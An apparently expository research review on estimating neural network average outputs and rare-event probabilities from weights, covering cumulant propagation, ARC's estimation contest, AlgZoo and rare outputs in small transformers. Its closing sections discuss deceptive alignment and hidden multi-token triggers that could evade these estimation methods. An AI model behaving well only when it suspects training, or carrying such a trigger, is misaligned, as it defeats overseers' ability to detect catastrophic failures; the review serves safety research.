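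These testers also assume that the examples are independent. For a Markov source with a known mixing time, we could apply them to widely spaced examples, as in blocking, but we would need a much longer run. If we know only that the source is ergodic, we can't say how far apart the examples would have to be.

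## Experiments on networks with random weights

When researchers draw the inputs and weights themselves, they know that both are Gaussian. They can then measure how wide a network has to be before calculating its average output from the weights beats sampling, a question the theorems leave open.

### Calculation against sampling at equal cost

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used five random seeds for the weights and tracked cumulants up to order K, with K from 1 to 4. They treated the average of 2³⁴ samples (about 17 billion) as the true answer, and measured compute in floating-point operations, mostly additions and multiplications.

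They also divided each squared error by the variance of the network's output. In these units, sampling with N samples has an expected squared error of exactly 1/N, so an error of 10⁻⁶ equals the expected error of sampling with a million samples.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000. Because sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to the compute it uses, they had 1,000 times lower squared error with the same compute, or equivalently needed a thousandth of the compute for the same error. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4, though the theory predicts that it would do better than sampling again on wider networks.

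Quasi-Monte Carlo is a harder baseline to beat than plain sampling because it replaces independent random inputs with inputs that cover the space more evenly. It improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

On networks with four hidden layers, the squared error also fell as predicted, like 1/nᴷ for large width n, so doubling the width divided it by about 4 for K = 2 and by about 16 for K = 4. On narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse. Without the corrections for repeated units, the error stopped falling as width increased. Results for tanh and for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, were similar to those for ReLU.

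The method compares better with sampling when measured by operation count than by running time. ARC says its algorithms often do worse than sampling on running time because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware. Most of the time goes on steps that account for only a small fraction of the operations. Wu and colleagues expect that better code would fix this, but they haven't shown it.

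### Rare events and distillation

To test estimates of rare-event probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and compared third-order cumulant propagation with sampling that used a similar amount of compute (5,695 samples).

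Once an event's probability falls below 1/N, always guessing 0 is more accurate than sampling. At a probability 100 times lower, about 1 in 570,000, cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30%. It was more accurate than every other method tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. These figures are averages over groups of networks with similar probabilities, so the error on a single network can be larger.

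An estimate calculated from the weights also has a gradient, so it can replace the sampled loss in training. Wu and colleagues used this gradient for distillation, training a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. The method worked, but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent with about the same number of operations per step. They suggest the estimates may get worse as training moves the student's weights away from their random starting values.

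### Moment matching against other approximations

Kuang and Lin compared their method, which matches means and covariances at each layer, with other ways of avoiding large samples. They took one network from each of 36 ensembles, which differed in architecture, activation and weights, and tested each network with three input distributions. They call these networks random, although some have trained weights.

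They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. They computed the divergence between each method's Gaussian estimate of the output and the Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, which they found by quasi-Monte Carlo.

The experiments compared moment matching with linearisation, which replaces the network with a linear function that agrees with it near the average input, and with two versions of the unscented method, which runs the network on a few carefully chosen inputs. When the inputs varied widely, linearisation's divergence was about 340 times that of moment matching in the median case. The median ratios for the two unscented versions were about 33 and 2,000. For small errors the divergence grows like the square of the error, so a ratio of 340 means an error about 18 times as large. Even when the inputs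 varied little, which suits linearisation, moment matching did better in all 32 cases where linearisation gave a finite result.

These results show that, on a variety of networks, moment matching beats approximations that use less compute. They don't show that it beats sampling, because Kuang and Lin didn't compare the two with equal compute.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Each entry in ARC's contest for better algorithms is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every unit for Gaussian inputs. Only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking. Entries may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not.

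AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error by the fraction of its operation budget that it used, and lower scores are better. The fraction counts as at least a set minimum, at first 0.5 and later 0.1, so an inaccurate program can't win just by using very few operations. For plain sampling, halving the number of samples doubles the mean squared error and halves the operations used, so the score stays the same as long as the fraction is above the minimum.

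The first main phase used networks of width 256 with 32 hidden layers, and a budget that allowed roughly 65,000 runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in this phase tended to be variations of sampling.

Sampling has an advantage in very deep networks, because cumulant propagation gets worse with depth and because depth degeneracy makes the outputs vary less, which reduces sampling error. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of the published methods, gives the variance of an output in these networks as only about 0.04. Plain sampling with the whole budget therefore has a squared error of about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

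The best-documented entries improved on this by choosing their inputs carefully. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so a program can handle the length of the input exactly and needs to sample only its direction. Several contestants used the same fixed set of 66,048 directions, made up of 129 sets of 256 mutually perpendicular vectors and their opposites. Any two vectors from different sets meet at the same angle, apart from sign, so the directions are spread very evenly.

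*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry based on this idea. Its squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 2.7 times lower than the plain sampling reference, and its score was 4.2 times better because it also used less of the budget. Another contestant proved that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed set of at most that many directions with non-negative weights does more than about 0.02% better on average.

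Some entries added a little calculation to the sampling. One team calculated the averages at the ninth layer and used the difference between these and the sampled averages to correct its final estimate, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The same team's purely analytic method had 77% less error than third-order cumulant propagation, but still about eight times the error of sampling with the evenly spread directions.

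The leading public entry had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of the error of entries that used the fixed directions. jamesrahenry found no published account of how the leading entry worked. Two entries with lower errors had disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard.

jamesrahenry also tested a simple analytic method against 2n samples, for networks of various depths and widths n. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At the contest's width of 256 and depth of 32, the two were about equal. But 2n is only 512 samples at this width, and the contest's budget allowed more than a hundred times as many, which favours sampling in networks this deep.

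### The second phase

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation. The new networks had width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers, so the ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64. The budget again allowed about 65,000 runs of the network.

This reversed the result. In 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a one-person team ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September explains how its entry calculates the averages without sampling. ARC's own third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to make it cheaper. Approximating the fourth cumulants from the covariances then halved the error at almost no extra cost:

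| Method | Squared error | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% |
| Means and covariances | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% |
| Third cumulants added | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50% |
| Fourth cumulants approximated | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 49% |
| Later version with cheaper arithmetic | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 25% |

Sampling with a quarter of the budget would have an error of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, more than 200 times that of the final version. The covariance method has a larger error than full-budget sampling, but its error is about 13 times smaller than that of sampling limited to the covariance method's budget.

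504aldo also measured which parts of the calculation matter. Every ReLU layer makes the distribution less Gaussian, and the effects persist in later layers. Keeping only the third cumulants that arose in the four most recent layers raised the error to about 10⁻⁶, more than 20 times that of the full third-order calculation. Ignoring the skewness of the sums in the last layer made the error ten times larger. Higher numerical precision made no difference, so the remaining error comes from the approximations, not rounding.

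The two phases also give a rough check of Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the squared error, divided by the output variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ. L/n is eight times smaller in Phase 2, so with K = 3 this error should be about 8³ = 512 times smaller if it scales as the bound does. The contestants' figures imply that third-order propagation had a squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in Phase 1 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2. After division by output variances of about 0.04 and 0.08, the error fell by a factor of about 500. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since the comparison uses only two network shapes and two different programs, but it supports the conjecture.

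On 10 September, the Phase 2 leaders had errors of 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ with about 15% of the budget. Plain sampling with the same share of the budget would have had an error of about 8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 400 times larger. The leaders hadn't published their methods, but they almost certainly relied mainly on calculation, because the evenly spread directions used in Phase 1 reduced the error by far less than a factor of 400. AIcrowd awards the score prizes after rerunning the chosen entries on new networks, so the public leaderboards don't determine the winners.

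ARC also wanted to see how much language models could contribute to a well-defined problem like this. 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments, and Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code.

### From random weights to learned ones

Wide random networks are the base case for ARC's plan to follow a network through training. Cumulant propagation works well on them, but partly because many small errors cancel.

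Suppose 1,000 units each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.03. A unit in the next layer adds them up with weights of size 1/√1,000. If the signs of the weights are random, the correlations typically change the variance of the sum by only about 0.04. If training makes all the signs equal, the variance rises from 1 to 31. Covariance propagation tracks these correlations, but the higher cumulants it omits can grow in the same way. This is why ARC wants explanations for trained networks.

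The rare-event results are also specific to random weights. In a random network, an output usually becomes large because many small contributions add up, and low-order cumulants describe this well. A trained network might instead respond to one particular trigger. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and adds 10 to the output, it raises the mean by 0.00001 and changes the variance by about 0.0001. An algorithm that tracks only means and covariances could easily miss the trigger, even if it estimates the average output accurately.

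The evenly spread directions may also lose some of their advantage on learned networks. Random weights have no preferred direction, so one fixed set of directions works well for almost every random network, but a learned network can depend strongly on a few directions that the set covers poorly. Plain sampling doesn't have this problem, because its expected error depends only on the output's variance and the number of samples.

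## Experiments on trained networks and real data

Researchers have got furthest with predicting trained networks from their weights when the networks are tiny.

### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC and its collaborators trained them on four kinds of simple algorithmic task, and want to work out each network's accuracy from its weights. They have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence of independent standard Gaussian inputs. These networks run for a fixed number of steps, so each is equivalent to a feed-forward network that uses the same weights in every layer.

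| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Predicted from the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes, almost exactly |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | Yes, about as efficiently as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

### The ten-parameter network

With only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The network has two hidden units, a and b. We can rescale them, without changing the output, so that their input weights are +1 and −1. After the first step, a is ReLU(x₀) and b is ReLU(−x₀). If x₀ is positive, the second step gives

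a = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀),  b = ReLU(q·x₀ − x₁),

where the weight p is between 0 and 1 and the weight q is at least 1. The network chooses the second position if B·b is larger than A·a, where A and B are positive numbers that come from the output weights. Otherwise it chooses the first.

If p and q were both 1, these would be the two units that compute |x₁ − x₂| in the first section, and the network would always be right. ARC built such a network by hand. In the trained network, p and q differ from 1, which leaves three cases:

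- If x₁ is above q·x₀, only a is on, and the network correctly chooses the first position.
- If x₁ is below p·x₀, only b is on, and it correctly chooses the second.
- In between, both are on, and it chooses the second position when x₁ is below c·x₀, where c = (Ap + Bq)/(A + B).

The network is perfect in the third case only if c is exactly 1, and training brought c to within about 1 part in 2,048 of that value. Negative values of x₀ work the same way, with a different c that is equally close to 1. The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin wedges between the lines x₁ = x₀ and x₁ = c·x₀, one for each sign of x₀.

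A pair of independent Gaussians is equally likely to point in any direction, so the error rate is the total angle of the wedges divided by 2π. Each wedge has an angle of about 1/4,096 radians, which gives an error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it as accurately.

### Counting surprise

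What ARC calls a full understanding requires an accurate estimate, but ARC also counts how surprising the explanation is, in bits. Checking something that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ adds 11.

For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them were larger than 1 in absolute value, which used 14 bits. It then compared two coefficients in each of the four regions where one unit is on, which used 4 bits, and found the two coefficients nearly equal in the two regions where both units are on, which used 22. The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains because the estimate is so accurate.

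ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, since training probably had to find the two near-equalities. But it argues for this informally and doesn't calculate the amount of optimisation.

In much deeper networks, going through the regions one by one would take more bits of surprise than writing down the weights. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and thinks it more or less fully understands the network.

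Some parts of the 432-parameter network are readable. One hidden unit approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. On the inputs 1, 3, 2, the first unit takes the values 0, 1, 3 and the second takes 1, 2, 0. Three more units compute a maximum minus the latest number, and in two of them the maximum leaves out one earlier number. This is useful because when the omitted number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 hidden units, and most of the trained network's 16 don't correspond to any of them. The trained network's other 11 units have denser connections, and the errors from all the approximations add up.

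ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says that success would be a major breakthrough. Sampling is hard to beat here, since 10,000 random sequences give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

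ARC regards this kind of manual analysis as a warm-up. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC says that an explanation of a network can be as hard for people to understand as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it.

### Rare outputs in language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three small transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model reads a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton asked how often a particular token gets the highest score when the input is random.

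The experiments used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, and Python code that ends with a colon. Each distribution draws its tokens independently, apart from a few fixed ones. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution gave the true probabilities, and the targets were 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of 0.

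Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event common and then weights each sample to correct for the change. Suppose an output appears only when two positions contain particular tokens, each with probability 1/1,000. If we raise both probabilities to 1/2, the output appears in a quarter of samples. Each appearance has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability.

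The simpler version uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score, and adjusts each position separately. The other runs a Markov chain that changes one token at a time and spends more time on inputs where the target's score is high. It can find combinations of tokens that matter together, such as when the score is high only if the last two tokens match.

The other two methods extrapolate from the network's activations on ordinary inputs. One treats the gap between the target's score and the highest score as Gaussian and calculates how often it reaches zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real activations into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 runs give about four billion.

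Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the Gaussian method. The Gaussian method was barely better than always guessing the best constant, a baseline that stands in for plain sampling. The importance sampling method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a Markov chain did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there.

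### How the scoring affects the ranking

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of 0. Importance sampling often gives 0 because none of the inputs it samples produces the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

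Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that someone who needs these estimates wouldn't know the true probabilities. They repeated the tests without the adjustment, using losses that stay finite at 0, and added a method of their own.

The method estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations. In each round, it discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest, and moves the copies with a Markov chain that may not fall below that round's cutoff. If half survive each round, reaching the target after 20 rounds gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

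The new method beat all the others on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model when the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. So Wu and Hilton's ranking depends partly on an adjustment that wouldn't be available in practice, and the best method depends on which kind of error matters more.

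The Markov chain needs a model of how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu used a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and in their tuning tests the Gaussian version typically had about five times the loss. They traced some of their largest underestimates to tails that still didn't match the real activations. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A probability of 10⁻⁹ means about four appearances in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate's standard error is almost half its value.

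### Moment matching on trained weights

Kuang and Lin tested moment matching on 36 networks, 16 of which had trained weights. But they trained these 16 on just ten random input–output pairs, which contain no pattern to learn.

A second experiment used Bayesian networks trained on real data from 11 standard regression datasets. Each weight in these networks has a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. The task was to calculate the mean and variance of the prediction for a known input. Moment matching came about ten times closer to the result of a million random draws, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, than an earlier method based on a power series did. The networks have only one hidden layer, and the randomness is in the weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about random inputs to a deep trained network.

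Moment matching is also fairly slow for large layers. On networks with five hidden layers of 400 units, it took 0.09 seconds, while running 65,536 samples took 1.8 seconds. At that rate, 0.09 seconds is enough for about 3,200 samples, which would estimate the mean to within about 2% of the output's standard deviation. Kuang and Lin don't report which method is more accurate with equal compute. Their formulas also don't cover attention, so they can't be applied directly to Wu and Hilton's transformers.

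### Predicting learning curves on images

A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as a set of photographs can predict how some learning methods perform on those photographs, even though samples from it would look like blurry noise.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studies kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training examples. Extremely wide networks whose hidden weights barely move during training behave the same way. The paper's theory assigns a number λ to every Hermite polynomial of the data, and kernel regression needs fewer examples to learn polynomials with a larger λ.

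To calculate λ, we rotate the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances γ₁, γ₂ and so on. For a common kernel of width s, λ is proportional to a product with one factor of γᵢ/s² for each time coordinate i appears. If these ratios are 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005 for the first three coordinates, the values are:

| Leading term of the polynomial | λ |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.02 |
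| z₁² | 0.01 |
| z₃ | 0.005 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.002 |

Kernel regression should therefore learn the square of the first coordinate before it learns the third coordinate. In the earlier theory of i.i.d. Gaussian inputs, all directions have equal variance, so this effect doesn't arise.

Karkada and colleagues proved that the formula holds for Gaussian data in the limit of wide kernels. They then used it to predict the test error on three image collections, including ImageNet. For artificial targets, they needed only the covariance of the images and the formula for the target. For real labels, they also had to estimate from labelled examples how much of each polynomial the target contains. The predictions closely matched the measured learning curves, including the actual number of examples needed.

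The order also held for ordinary networks, whose hidden weights change during training. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks on polynomials of Gaussian data and of small colour images. The time to learn each polynomial was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so in the table above, z₁z₂ should take about seven times as long as z₁. This experiment used artificial targets, so it doesn't show that the formula predicts a network's learning curve on real labels.

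### Where the Gaussian prediction fails

Karkada and colleagues found that the predictions were less accurate on simpler data, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST and tables of measurements, because the individual coordinates of these data look less Gaussian.

Whether Gaussian data can predict a model's test error can also depend on the loss function. In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) trained linear models on inputs whose values cluster around two points. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance predicted the test error correctly when the loss was the squared error, but not when they mixed in some absolute error.

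The average squared error depends only on means and covariances, unlike the average absolute error. For example, if a model's errors are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their average square is 1, the same as for a standard Gaussian, but their average absolute value is 1, compared with 0.80 for the Gaussian.

This helps explain the success on images, since kernel regression uses the squared error. It doesn't guarantee success on all data, because a kernel also uses products of the inputs. For example, the covariance of x₁² and x₂² depends on fourth-order statistics, which can differ between the data and a Gaussian with the same covariance.

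Yaakoubi and colleagues also derived a correction that keeps the true distribution of the data along the average model's weight vector and treats the rest as Gaussian. The reason is that the trained linear model's output on a new input behaves like the output of the average model over many training sets plus an independent Gaussian. The derivation relies on an unproved extension of a theorem about Gaussian data, but the result agreed with their simulations.

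The Gaussian prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose inputs in one class are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and inputs in the other are standard Gaussian. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Gaussian theory predicts that no classifier can do better than guessing. But a small ReLU network can separate them almost perfectly by checking whether the input is very close to +1 or −1.

In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained two-layer networks on generated data with adjustable higher-order cumulants. The networks learned the mean and covariance first and the higher cumulants later. A prediction that treats the inputs as Gaussian may therefore be accurate early in training and fail later.

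### How far training runs diverge

Even if we can predict a network's average error, its exact trained weights may depend on tiny differences in its initial weights. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, measured this on a network with 83 parameters that classifies iris flowers. They used the whole training set at every step, so nothing was random after initialization. They then retrained the network after changing the initial weights by as little as 10⁻¹⁴.

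With a learning rate of 0.01, the two sets of weights slowly moved apart, but not exponentially, and the loss curves were indistinguishable. With a learning rate of 1, the distance typically grew exponentially at a rate of about 0.33 per step. This multiplies a difference by about 1.39 each step, and by a hundred million in about 56 steps. Knowing the initial weights a million times more precisely would delay the divergence by only about 42 steps. Danovski and colleagues averaged the rate of 0.33 only over starting points where the growth was clearly exponential.

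*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training proceeds. Danovski and colleagues similarly found that, at the low learning rate, changes made after 4,000 steps mostly stayed the same size or slowly shrank.

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so Kwok and colleagues also matched up the units before comparing networks. In another test, they checked whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two networks' weights, which would mean that the networks lie in separate low-loss regions. They concluded that small changes can send training to different minima. Two such networks could still have nearly the same accuracy, so this doesn't conflict with predicting average learning curves.

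An algorithm can still reproduce a particular run exactly if it uses the same data order and the same rounding. But a shortcut that approximates the weights would soon become inaccurate in the chaotic cases.

### Larger models, natural text and hidden triggers

Parulekar and Liu point out that all the evidence on rare outputs comes from models with at most four layers, and that nobody has tested their assumptions about activations at modern scale. The inputs were also unlike natural text, where each word depends on the ones before it. One of the importance sampling methods requires independent tokens by definition. Wu and Hilton suggest using another language model to generate the inputs and adapting the methods to it.

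They also studied only single-token outputs, while the failures people worry about usually involve long answers or actions. One way to define such a failure precisely is to have a second model judge the answer, for example by asking it whether some code contains a bug.

Part of Wu and Hilton's motivation is deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when clues suggest it is still in training. They propose choosing an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic output. None of these experiments included a network trained to behave differently on rare inputs.

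Such a network could be much harder to analyse than the ones tested. A trigger made of ten particular tokens, each with probability 1/1,000, has probability 10⁻³⁰, far below the 10⁻⁹ in the experiments. If the output changes only when all ten are present, gradients don't help importance sampling find the trigger. The activations on ordinary inputs might also contain no sign of the trigger, in which case extrapolating from them would fail too.

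Estimating an output's probability can still be easier than finding an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

Wu and colleagues suggest that methods for random networks might extend to trained ones if the weights are split into a structured part, which training selected, and a random remainder. If such a method estimated the probabilities of rare events well, gradient descent could reduce the probability of a failure that had never occurred during training. They have not yet developed one.
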